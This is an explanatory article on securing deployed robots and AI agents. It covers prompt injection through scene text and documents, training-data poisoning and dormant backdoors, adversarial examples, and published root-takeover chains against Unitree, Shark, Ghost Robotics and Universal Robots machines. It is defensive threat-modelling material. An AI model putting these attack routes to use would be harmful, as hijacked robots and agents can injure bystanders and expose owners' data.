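# Cybersecurity of deployed autonomous systems: protecting AI models and hardware from attack

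## Deployed autonomous systems and what attackers want from them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robots, self-driving vehicles, drones and AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps and carry them out through tools, files or accounts. Securing a deployed system means stopping other people from taking it over, misleading it, damaging it or copying its model. Much of this work is ordinary computer security, but some of it is new because trained models now make choices that hand-written programs used to make, and because many of these machines work in places where anyone can walk up to them.

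### One decision, from camera to motor

One example is Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics that photographs equipment on inspection rounds in factories and power plants. Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics* describes a service in which a Google model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, has read the gauges in those photographs for customers since 8 April 2026. The model interprets pictures in this service, but in an earlier experiment, described in Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, a model from the same family directed the robot around a living room.

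Suppose a person writes an instruction in ordinary English to put the shoes by the front door on the shoe rack. The model requests a photograph, a camera on the robot turns light into an array of numbers, and the model finds a shoe in the image. It then calls "pickup", one of a short list of tools. Each tool is a small script that translates the model's request into a command for Spot's application programming interface (API), the set of commands the robot accepts from outside programs. The engineers supplied only tools for moving between places, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. The model plans the order of the tasks, while Spot's own motion software plans the movements and drives the motors. The tool then reports the result, such as that the hand is already full, and the model chooses its next action.

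Boston Dynamics compares the model in this set-up to a person holding the robot's tablet controller. An attacker who can steer the model can likewise do whatever those tools allow.

Autonomous systems also rely on accelerators, firmware and middleware. An accelerator is a processor built for AI calculations, such as a GPU, that runs the model in a data centre or inside the machine. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid robot security, gives the Jetson Orin as an example of an onboard accelerator. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware. *BostonDynamics*, a page by the university UMBC about its own Spot robot, calls for tracking versions of both the firmware and the Jetson software. Middleware carries messages between the parts of a robot. Many robots use ROS 2, which passes messages through a standard called DDS.

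The radio link is usually Wi-Fi. Spot can run its own network for the tablet to join, or it can connect to the site's network. The operator logs in with an account. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), an administrator's account can configure the robot, while an ordinary user's can only operate it.

That paper also describes how Spot received updates in 2024. An administrator chose when to upload each new release to the robot, which checked the manufacturer's digital signature before installing it. Because no network service delivered the release, the company saw no "over the air" risk. But since version 5.0 of Orbit, the software that manages a fleet of these robots, Spot can get updates over the air, according to The Robot Report. The models behind the inspection service change in the cloud without the customer installing anything, and customers must share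 data to use them. Any assessment of Spot's security now has to include the supplier's servers.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts all these parts into four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud and data. The scheme also fits a driverless car, whose cameras and brakes belong to the physical layer, route planning to the decision layer, and online maps and remote updates to the cloud layer.

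A software agent, such as one that answers a company's email, has fewer parts. A language model reads the request, plans the steps and calls tools to open the mailbox, look up an order or send a reply. Vassilev's presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, sketches an architecture in which an orchestration library connects the model to documents, databases, web pages and outside applications. The agent has no motors, so its decisions take effect through tool calls. It usually acts with the permissions of a person's account, and a payment or a deleted file can be as hard to undo as a collision.

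### What there is to lose

Security engineers classify losses as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017) defines these terms for US federal agencies. Confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and the ability to use it.

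For the inspection robot, confidentiality fails if a thief removes the storage and reads months of photographs of the plant. Spot encrypts its storage with a key unique to each robot, so the disk alone should be useless. Integrity fails if somebody alters the software so that it reports a dangerous pressure as normal. Availability fails if somebody blocks the radio link and the robot stops, leaving a leak unreported.

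The security objectives in Boston Dynamics' paper are a fair guide to what attackers want. An attacker may want to control the robot, stop it from working, or take the data it holds, including live images. An attacker can also use a robot on a company network to reach other machines, which may interest them far more than the robot does. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that its Spot robot cannot prevent a person from carrying it away, and the design concentrates on attackers who have the machine in their hands only briefly. All of this is the manufacturer's own account of its design, and a customer would still want test results.

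### Security and safety

Security deals with intentional harm, while safety deals with accidental harm. A robot can be unsafe even if nobody attacks it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that rigid frames, high-torque actuators and sharp edges pose risks even when the software works correctly.

Safety and security overlap when an attack causes an injury. Feng and colleagues use the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A hostile laser pulse or a chance reflection can make the sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there. Either way, the vehicle brakes hard for no reason, and the driver behind has the same half second to react. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the deliberate version a "security-induced safety failure".

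Feng and colleagues give three examples of such routes from a breach to physical harm. The first is the false laser signal, which a comparison with another sensor might have caught. In the second, an unknown program joins the robot's middleware and publishes a speed command that pushes a motor beyond its safe range. This works because the middleware doesn't authenticate the sender. The third and slowest route begins when someone plants training examples that teach the model a hidden response. The robot then behaves normally for months until a particular scene triggers that response. Checking where the training data came from could have stopped this attack.

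Safety engineering alone is not enough to protect against deliberate attacks, because much of it deals with random faults. A second sensor protects well against a sensor failure, since two sensors seldom fail at once. But an attacker can target both, and can time the attack for when someone is standing in front of the machine.

### What AI adds to ordinary computer security

Most of Spot's published protections, such as passwords, encryption and signed software, would also suit a bank's server. AI systems need them all, but three properties of trained models create problems that these protections do not address.

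The first property is that a model learns its behaviour from data. A tester can confirm that Spot enforces its limit of six login attempts per account per minute. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising a person in a dim corridor, so engineers train a model to do it, and no test covers every corridor. A digital signature proves that a file is the one the manufacturer released, but not how the model in it will respond to a picture unlike any in its training data. NIST (2025) adds, in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptography. Engineers adopt defences because they appear to work, but stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published ones.

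An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model misreads it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. The classic case is an altered stop sign that a vision system classifies as a speed limit sign.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. According to Vassilev, corrupting only about 0.001% of the data, or ten examples in a million, can induce failures. The misbehaviour can be a backdoor that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears, so performing well on ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned.

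The second property is that a language model's inputs can act as commands. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the difficulty in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database can keep instructions and data apart, so a programmer can ensure that text typed into a web form never runs as a command. But a language model receives both as one stretch of text, with no division between them, and predicts what comes next regardless of who wrote each part.

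In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in the material a model reads, and the model follows them. A job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness. If so, designers have to limit what a model can do after a successful attack, especially when it can call tools.

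The living-room experiment shows how naturally the problem arises in a robot. Spot followed instructions handwritten on a whiteboard, as intended, but a robot that takes orders this way needs to know whose handwriting to obey. Liu and colleagues stress that in such cases the camera can be working perfectly and the text read correctly. The fault lies in giving text in the scene the authority of the user. A filter for malicious language would not catch an instruction such as "go to the loading bay", because the sentence itself is harmless.

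The third property is that a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are a valuable file, because whoever has them can run or alter the model. Model extraction means copying a model by reading its weights, observing the hardware it runs on, or collecting enough of its answers to imitate it. An adversary who knows a model's internals can also search for adversarial examples at leisure. Where the weights are kept therefore matters. Customers of Spot's inspection service reach its models on the supplier's servers, whereas a drone that must recognise objects without a connection carries its weights into the field. In both cases, the weights pass through an accelerator's memory while the model runs, and GPU memory has its own weaknesses.

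### A short history

Everything from before 2025 in this account is history. The products have changed since, though several of the missing checks are still missing elsewhere.

In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network, entering through its entertainment system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A chip linking that system to the car's control network had accepted replacement firmware without checking a signature. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) still treats the step from entertainment to safety-critical functions, such as collision avoidance, as a threat that earlier surveys neglected. It also cites the 2022 theft of a Toyota RAV4 through the car's internal message network, known as CAN. That attack required physical access to the car, and it worked because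 basic CAN gives a receiving unit no way to verify the sender.

Over the same period, researchers studied how to deceive models. Spam filters were an early target, in 2004. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group showed that these examples fooled the neural networks then used for images. These methods required full knowledge of the model, but later ones, according to NIST, needed only its outputs. Researchers also attacked models using physical objects, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs.

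The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers were starting to build language models into other software. By 2024, a method called RoboPAIR could search automatically for prompts that made language-model robots, some simulated and some real, behave unsafely. Liu and colleagues point out that such an attack works only if the model accepts the bad instruction, the planner turns it into a workable plan, and the body can carry it out. Many attacks that succeed as text fail at the last step because the object is out of reach or a collision limit stops the movement, so counting every failure to refuse as a successful attack on the robot overstates the danger.

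By August 2026 Liu and colleagues had collected 58 attacks and 61 defences involving robots and related systems. Half of the attacks involved cameras and other sensors, and only two involved the memory and retrieved documents that newer agents increasingly depend on. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a measure of risk, since they reflect what researchers chose to study. Evidence of real attacks is even scarcer for some machines. In 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid robot, though researchers have since disclosed serious flaws in Unitree's humanoids. Few humanoids were in service at the time, so the lack of known attacks is little evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker.

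## Listing the parts and ranking the threats

Because so few real attacks are on record, the people who secure a robot have to start from the machine and work out what could go wrong with it. They produce a threat model, a written statement of what they are protecting, who might attack it, and by what routes. The example here is an invented company that runs 200 wheeled robots to inspect warehouses. Each robot has a camera, a radio, an onboard model and an account with the manufacturer's cloud service.

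### The inventory

The first step is to list the system's hardware, software, models and data. For the robot itself, Surve and colleagues' review of humanoids has a workable checklist of seven layers: the body and motors, the sensors, data processing, middleware, decision-making, the application, and the interface with people. Going through the layers in turn makes it harder to overlook a microphone or a service port. A manufacturer's documents may omit such parts, which is one reason researchers take robots apart. Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, calls this "robot teardown" in its list *Research papers*.

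A software bill of materials lists every software component in a product, with its version and supplier. When somebody discloses a flaw in a library, the company can search the list instead of examining each robot. An AI bill of materials also records which version of each model is running, who trained it and on what data. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommends such lists together with signed manifests and fixed version numbers, so that a component can't change unnoticed. A bill of materials doesn't verify what it lists, though, so the entry for training data may rest only on the supplier's word.

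Suppliers belong in the inventory too. Sghaier and colleagues describe how newer cars replace many single-purpose control units with a few zone controllers and one central computer. This design shortens the hardware list, but more companies now have code in the car, and they stay in contact with the manufacturer to deliver updates.

The inventory for a software agent covers its tools, its memory, the document stores it searches and any other agents it can start. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* also includes whether the agent is run by a provider, by the company itself or on a local device. Whoever runs the agent controls its memory and logs, so a company using a provider's agent may have no records to examine after an incident.

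### Where trust changes hands

The next step is to diagram how data moves. In the invented fleet, pictures go from the camera to the model, the model's choices go to the motion software, reports go up to the cloud, and missions and updates come down. A technician's laptop sometimes connects to the service port.

The team then marks each trust boundary, which is a place where data or commands pass from one party's control to another's. The radio link and the cloud login are obvious ones. The camera lens is another, because anyone in the warehouse can hold a sign in front of it.

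Surve and colleagues found that attacks in 89 studies clustered at such interfaces, even when the attacks seemed unrelated. They want each interface to restrict who may communicate and what they may send, check that commands are within safe bounds, and keep a record. They argue that the clustering comes from how humanoids are built, not from what researchers chose to study, but a review of published work can't really separate the two explanations.

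Boundaries between software agents are easier to miss. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful credential for a company's code repositories. When the assistant hands a task to a less trusted agent, the credential leaks to that agent, and an outsider can then delete a repository by sending the agent a request. A credential that worked only for the original task would have prevented this, and somebody would have asked for one if a diagram had shown the handover as a boundary.

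### Catalogues of known attacks

The team asks what an attacker could do at each boundary. Published catalogues help, though none covers a whole robot.

The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on the model by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. A sticker that makes the inspection robot misread a label would be an "evasion" attack on the integrity of a predictive system already in use. Prompt injection appears under four headings, because it can break availability, integrity or privacy, or enable misuse. The taxonomy is good for checking that no kind of attack has been forgotten. It leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept.

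MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (the attacker's immediate goal) and technique (how the attacker pursues it). It has grown fast. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques that September, and the training company EC-Council has since counted 16 tactics and 170 techniques, though the second figure may include sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that new versions now come out monthly and that users can filter techniques by maturity. The filter helps with ranking threats because a technique marked "feasible" has worked in research, which is weaker evidence than use by a criminal.

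ATLAS also helps a team see how attacks fit together. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for the techniques that attackers depend on. A check at one of those steps can block several routes. The catalogue covers physical attacks too. The copy kept by MISP, a threat-sharing project, has an entry for laser pointers and patterned stickers used against sensors. But a case study proves only that an attack worked somewhere, and is little evidence of how likely it is against this fleet. For ordinary break-ins, the team also needs MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October release covers company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, with new entries on attacks against US water utilities.

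For agents, the usual starting point is a list from OWASP, an open community that publishes rankings of software risks. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for its ten entries, which are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, illustrates a cascading failure with a security agent that misclassifies harmless traffic as an attack. Other agents act on the alert and shut down the company's network, causing an outage that independent confirmation of the attack before the shutdown would have prevented.

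The entries overlap, however. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out old attachments, the attack involves both a hijacked goal and a misused tool. The order reflects the industry in general, so a company shouldn't copy it as its own ranking. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) used research on thousands of incidents to revise a companion list for language-model applications. That list links its entries to NIST, ATLAS and the agent list.

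### Grading the attackers

The team lists attackers first by access: a passer-by, somebody within radio range, a technician, a supplier's employee, a stranger on the internet. It then considers their resources. RAND (2024), an American research institute, defined five grades of attacker and five matching security levels for AI weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same grades, with these upper limits for a single operation:

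| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime group or insider | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state group, ordinary operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
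| Top state, highest-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders get the same grade as crime groups, despite having far less money, because they already have access. Attack equipment is also often cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, which is a good reason to include the robot's service port on the diagram.

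The grades apply to robots better than the levels do. RAND considered only the theft of weights, and assumed very large models that customers reach online. Level SL2 includes keeping weights only on servers, so a robot with its model on board can't meet that benchmark as written, however well its maker protects the chip. The top level fits a warehouse robot even less well, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for AI data centres.

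The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, faulty configurations and compromised software packages, or deceive staff, because these attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. The experts were considering the theft of research secrets from AI companies, but the same mistakes can give attackers access to a fleet's cloud account.

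### Ranking the threats

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody nearby takes over a robot by radio, and that such an attack reaches one robot. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that somebody exploits a flaw in the cloud accounts, which reaches all 200. Multiplying the chance by the reach gives the expected number of robots affected each year:

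- Radio takeover: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1
- Cloud account flaw: 0.02 × 200 = 4

The radio attack is five times as likely, but the cloud flaw ranks first because its expected effect is forty times as large. That average does not show how uneven the loss would be. In 49 years out of 50 the cloud flaw does no harm, and in the other year the company loses control of every robot at once.

Now suppose that one robot works beside people in a loading bay near the street, while the other 199 run behind fences. The nearby attacker would reach the one in the loading bay. Count the takeover of a fenced robot as 1 unit of harm, and the takeover of the robot beside people as W units:

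- Radio takeover: 0.10 × W
- Cloud account flaw: 0.02 × (199 + W)

The radio attack ranks first once W is above about 50. If the company considers a takeover beside people 1,000 times as bad as one behind a fence, the radio attack scores 100 and the cloud flaw about 24. This change in ranking depends on where the attacker can stand. If the radio attack were equally likely to hit any of the 200 robots, the one in the loading bay would have only a 0.05% chance of being hit, and the cloud flaw would be the greater danger to the people there too.

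One objection is that these probabilities are guesses, and that multiplying them makes them look like measurements. RAND's experience gives this objection some support. Its experts rated the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5, and they agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers but much less about states. Several also said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases will be too low.

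But a ranking can be reliable even when the numbers behind it are very rough. Suppose the radio attack's chance is between 5% and 30%, and the cloud flaw's is between 0.5% and 5%. With every robot behind a fence, the radio attack affects between 0.05 and 0.3 robots a year and the cloud flaw between 1 and 10. These ranges don't overlap, so the cloud flaw comes first whichever guesses are right. With one robot in the loading bay and W at 1,000, the ranges are 50 to 300 for the radio attack and 6 to 60 for the cloud flaw. These overlap slightly, so the radio attack probably comes first, but better information could change the order.

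The ranking of the threats is more certain than the size of the budget. If each takeover behind a fence costs $5,000, the cloud flaw costs an expected $20,000 a year, and a $6,000 measure that halves its chance is worth buying because it saves $10,000. At the low estimate of 0.5%, the same measure saves only $2,500. Since the decision depends on the estimate, it would help to refine it before spending, perhaps by splitting it into parts. For example, ten attempts a year with a 1% chance of success each give a yearly chance of about 9.6%, and the company can at least count attempts in its logs.

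Surve and colleagues scored three humanoid robots against a grid of 39 attacks and 35 defences, weighted by risk. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. The researchers checked the method with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show how much the scores depend on the chosen weights, but not whether the weights are right.

Carmakers mostly avoid stating probabilities. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, sets out a threat analysis in which engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy harm of each scenario. They then trace the attack paths and rate the feasibility of each, for instance by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the engineers decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or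 retain the risk. The method suits machines that can injure people, and vehicle type-approval rules also call for a risk assessment. The standard has no catalogue of attacks on trained models, so a team also needs NIST or ATLAS. Because the harm ratings cover road users, the manufacturer has to account separately for the difference between an attack on one car and an attack on a whole fleet.

### Why ordinary severity scores miss physical harm

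When researchers disclose a flaw, it usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but it does not include the risk of injury.

*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) describes a plug-in car device whose default password was "password". An attacker could use it to crash the car, yet CVSS version 3 scored the flaw at 7.6 out of 10, or 8.8 if the analyst recorded that the damage spread beyond the device. CVSS 3 also gives an attack over the internet a weight of 0.85 and one that requires touching the machine only 0.2. That difference makes sense for a server in a locked room, but not for a robot in an airport, where passers-by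 can touch it.

Their alternative, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), raises the weight for physical access to 0.62 in public places and 0.4 in restricted ones. It adds a safety value, H, of 0.15 for danger to surroundings and 0.35 for danger to people. In the simpler case, where the damage stays within the flawed component, the impact part of the score becomes:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2 × H]

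C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Danger to people adds about 2.7 points, and danger to surroundings adds about 1.2.

A flaw's RVSS score can be lower or higher than its CVSS score. A small educational robot from Robotis accepted movement commands without checking who sent them. This flaw scored 9.1 under CVSS but 7.7 under RVSS, because an attacker would normally need to be close by and have physical access to the robot. A fault in ROS 2 middleware rose from 0 under CVSS to 5.9 under RVSS, because CVSS gave no weight to a library that does no harm by itself.

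RVSS has its own weaknesses. It raises the score of older flaws to penalise manufacturers who leave them unrepaired, so the score reflects neglect as well as severity. Scores also stop at 10, which both a slow telepresence robot and an industrial arm received, though the arm can do far more damage. Most of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which sells protection for robots, and they tested the system on only four flaws. Since then, CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, has let analysts record a danger to human safety, but the basic score still leaves it out. To choose which patches to install first, the invented company would have to add that information for its loading bay and work out how many of its robots an attack could reach, which no severity score measures.

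### Recording what the company accepts

No company can fix every risk, so the last step is to write down which ones it will accept. The invented company might accept that a thief could steal a fenced robot if the robot's storage is encrypted. A useful entry includes the risk, the reason for accepting it, the manager who agreed and the change that would reopen the decision. Moving a second robot into the loading bay should be one such change, because it would alter the ranking even if the software stayed the same.

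## Securing radio links, cloud accounts, firmware and updates

The invented warehouse company had to rank two threats, a takeover by radio and a flaw in the manufacturer's cloud accounts. Researchers have since taken over commercial robots by each route, and in one case by combining them. They mostly used faults that have troubled routers and web servers for decades, such as shared passwords and commands that need no login. None of these takeovers relied on the voice and text commands that can mislead a robot's model. RAND argues that existing best practices for computer-controlled machines could mitigate the risks of robots in most contexts if people apply them properly, but manufacturers have often failed to do so.

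### Two takeovers of Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree sells robots cheap enough for independent researchers to buy. The robots have no keyboard, so during set-up the owner's phone sends the Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. Two separate takeovers of Unitree robots began over this Bluetooth link.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first, called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It gave an attacker root access, meaning full control of the operating system, on two four-legged models and two humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but Unitree had built the same keys into every unit, and Makris had published them that July. An attacker could pass as the owner just by sending a fixed word encrypted with those keys. The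 robot then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a command that ran with root access, so the attacker could put another command in either field. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) reports four CVEs, the public identifiers given to disclosed flaws, in this chain.

The published demonstration only rebooted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could plant a program in the start-up routine that steals data and blocks new firmware. The researchers also said that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range.

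Olivier Laflamme published the second takeover, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. It has two routes to root access on the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. An attacker on the same network can use the first route. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists three weaknesses behind it. A bridge passed messages from the network to the robot's DDS middleware without requiring a login. Any program on the robot could read a file containing a secret key. The third weakness was in the robot's AI chatbot, which mattered to the attack only because it accepted file uploads. It did not check where it saved them, so an attacker could place a file in a folder whose contents another service would run as root.

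The second route, CVE-2026-76640, starts within Bluetooth range. The robot answered a first request from any device, even an unpaired one, by sending its encrypted key. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the key, but *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the cloud did so for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the robot belonged to that account. With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and exploit faults in the code that handled them to gain root access. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's finding that the same key also protected the set-up of a second communication channel, so a single leak exposed both channels.

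| Link in the chain | UniPwn (2025) | UniBLEed by Bluetooth (2026) | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Robot trusts a fixed word | Robot answers any device nearby | Proof that the owner approves |
| Key | Same in every robot | Cloud gives it to any account | A unique key in 2025, an ownership check in 2026 |
| Wi-Fi settings | Text runs as a command | Text alters a settings file, and overlong input overwrites memory | Limits on content and length |
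| Final step | Command runs as root | Command runs as root | Least privilege for the set-up service |

The newer design was better in one respect, because a key from one G1 no longer opened all the others. An attacker needed a separate key for each robot, but the cloud's missing check made every key easy to get. The last two rows hardly changed in eleven months, and better keys would not have fixed those faults. Programmers avoid them by treating a network name only as data, never as part of a command, and by using languages that prevent overlong input from overwriting memory. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. A set-up service that could change only Wi-Fi settings would not have given the attacker access to the motors.

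Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He tested the spread from robot to robot on only two G1s in one room, so an outbreak across a warehouse is plausible but untested. In the version he demonstrated, infecting each new robot required another key from Unitree's cloud, so Unitree could block that version centrally. It did so in July 2026 by adding the ownership check. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

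The firmware took longer to fix, and a day after publication The Hacker News could not confirm that any release resolved the flaws. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the chain, but Laflamme had not checked. Owners should install it but not yet rely on it for protection.

Unitree's handling of vulnerability reports changed more than its code did. In 2025 it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre after two months, and it didn't announce that it had finished most of the fixes until nine days after the two researchers went public. In 2026 it worked with Laflamme throughout and paid $5,000 for the two exploit chains.

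### The same gaps in other machines

Yarbo's robot mowers all shared one root password, so anyone who learned it from one mower could use it on any other they could reach. This is a simpler version of UniPwn's shared key problem. The security company IOActive (2026) has been finding such faults since 2017, when it identified nearly 50 flaws in over a dozen robots.

Shark's robot vacuums avoided that mistake because each had its own digital certificate to identify it to the company's cloud. But the certificates carried excessive permissions. Modern Robotics describes how a researcher known as tokay0 used the certificate from one vacuum to control another he had bought. On models with the necessary hardware, he could reach the vacuum's camera, its map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He also saw replies of the kind associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers, which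 indicates how many vacuums may have been exposed. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja fixed it in the cloud by 20 July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, had a control page with no login. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) warns that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could also join a session without the operator noticing, and an attacker on the network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The advisory, dated 27 July, reported no fix.

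Industrial arms from the Danish company Universal Robots had a similar problem. A remote-control service in their PolyScope 5 software passed text to the operating system as a command and required no login. The flaw, CVE-2026-8153, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) reports that version 5.25.1 fixes it and that an attack works only if the owner has enabled the service and the attacker can reach it. It adds that nobody had reported any exploitation by 11 May 2026.

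### Counting the published flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. According to Modern Robotics, the first analysis found that attackers could exploit the flaws in 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required physical access to the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 described flaws that attackers could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user.

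Like Liu and colleagues' counts of attacks, these figures reflect what researchers chose to examine. Most of the 1,134 records also seem to concern drones and AI software, so the 79.1% is only a rough guide to robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. The database therefore misses flaws in robots that no researcher can afford.

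The same bias probably affects which kinds of flaw are recorded. Many companies refuse to pay for reports of attacks that require physical access, so researchers have less reason to look for them or publish them. For the share of remote and nearby attacks to fall to half, the database would have to be missing 660 flaws of other kinds, which would bring the total to 1,794, twice the 897 remote and nearby ones. That is possible but not very likely. It is reasonable to secure the radio and the cloud account first, but the count of eight does not prove that a passer-by can do little harm.

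More worryingly, the group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255 robot records, or 49.8%, against 90% for AI software. Some of this gap may reflect poor communication. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a fix, while a robot manufacturer may release new firmware without listing what it fixes. An owner who can't tell whether a fix exists still has much the same problem as one who has no fix. Хакер reported on 2 September that it was unclear whether users could get Unitree's patches, although version 1.5.5.0 had come out the day before.

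The security company VicOne helped to build the database. Its researchers also organise the community's hacking village, according to the group's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", yet VicOne (2026) used findings from the community's event to shape a free add-on for testing simulated robots. VicOne sells protection, so it gains if robots look unsafe. This is a reason for caution about the group's judgements, such as its estimate that 81 robot flaws could have serious physical effects, but only a weak reason to doubt its simple counts, which other people can check against public records.

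### Keys, pairing and ownership

The defences work best in sequence, because later ones depend on earlier ones. The first is a unique key for each device. Ideally, the robot's chip generates a key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. The manufacturer records the public key and can then recognise the robot without holding the private key.

If extracting a key from one of the invented company's 200 robots costs an attacker $5,000 in labour and equipment, a key shared by the whole fleet would give access to every robot for $25 each. Unique keys would raise the total to $1 million, but the manufacturer would have to pay for an extra production step and a system that tracks keys when a workshop replaces a circuit board. It also needs a way to replace keys in the field, since a key copied from Unitree's cloud before July 2026 may still work.

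A shared key causes no visible trouble until somebody publishes it. The customer can check for one beforehand by comparing the certificates on two robots, which should differ. Later, if one robot appears to connect from two places at once, its key may have been copied.

Robots should use authenticated pairing. Before a robot accepts a new phone or controller, both devices should prove that they know something a passer-by doesn't, such as a code printed under the battery cover. Another method is a button on the robot that allows pairing for two minutes. Someone then has to walk to every machine, which takes ten hours for 200 robots at three minutes each. The button is also poor protection in a public place.

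If a robot joins a new network or gains a new controller when no employee has touched it, pairing has failed. The robot should therefore report every such change and show the operator all connected controllers, which would have exposed the second session on the Vision 60. Every message after pairing also needs a cryptographic check of who sent it and whether it is new. Otherwise an attacker can wait for the owner to pair correctly and then take over the connection. Cryptography cannot prevent radio jamming, so the robot also needs a safe state for a lost connection, usually a controlled stop, and a physical stop button that works without the radio.

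The cloud server has to check on every request whether the requester has any right to the robot in question. Unitree's and Shark's services both identified the requester but did not make this check. A robot's certificate should let it send and receive only its own messages.

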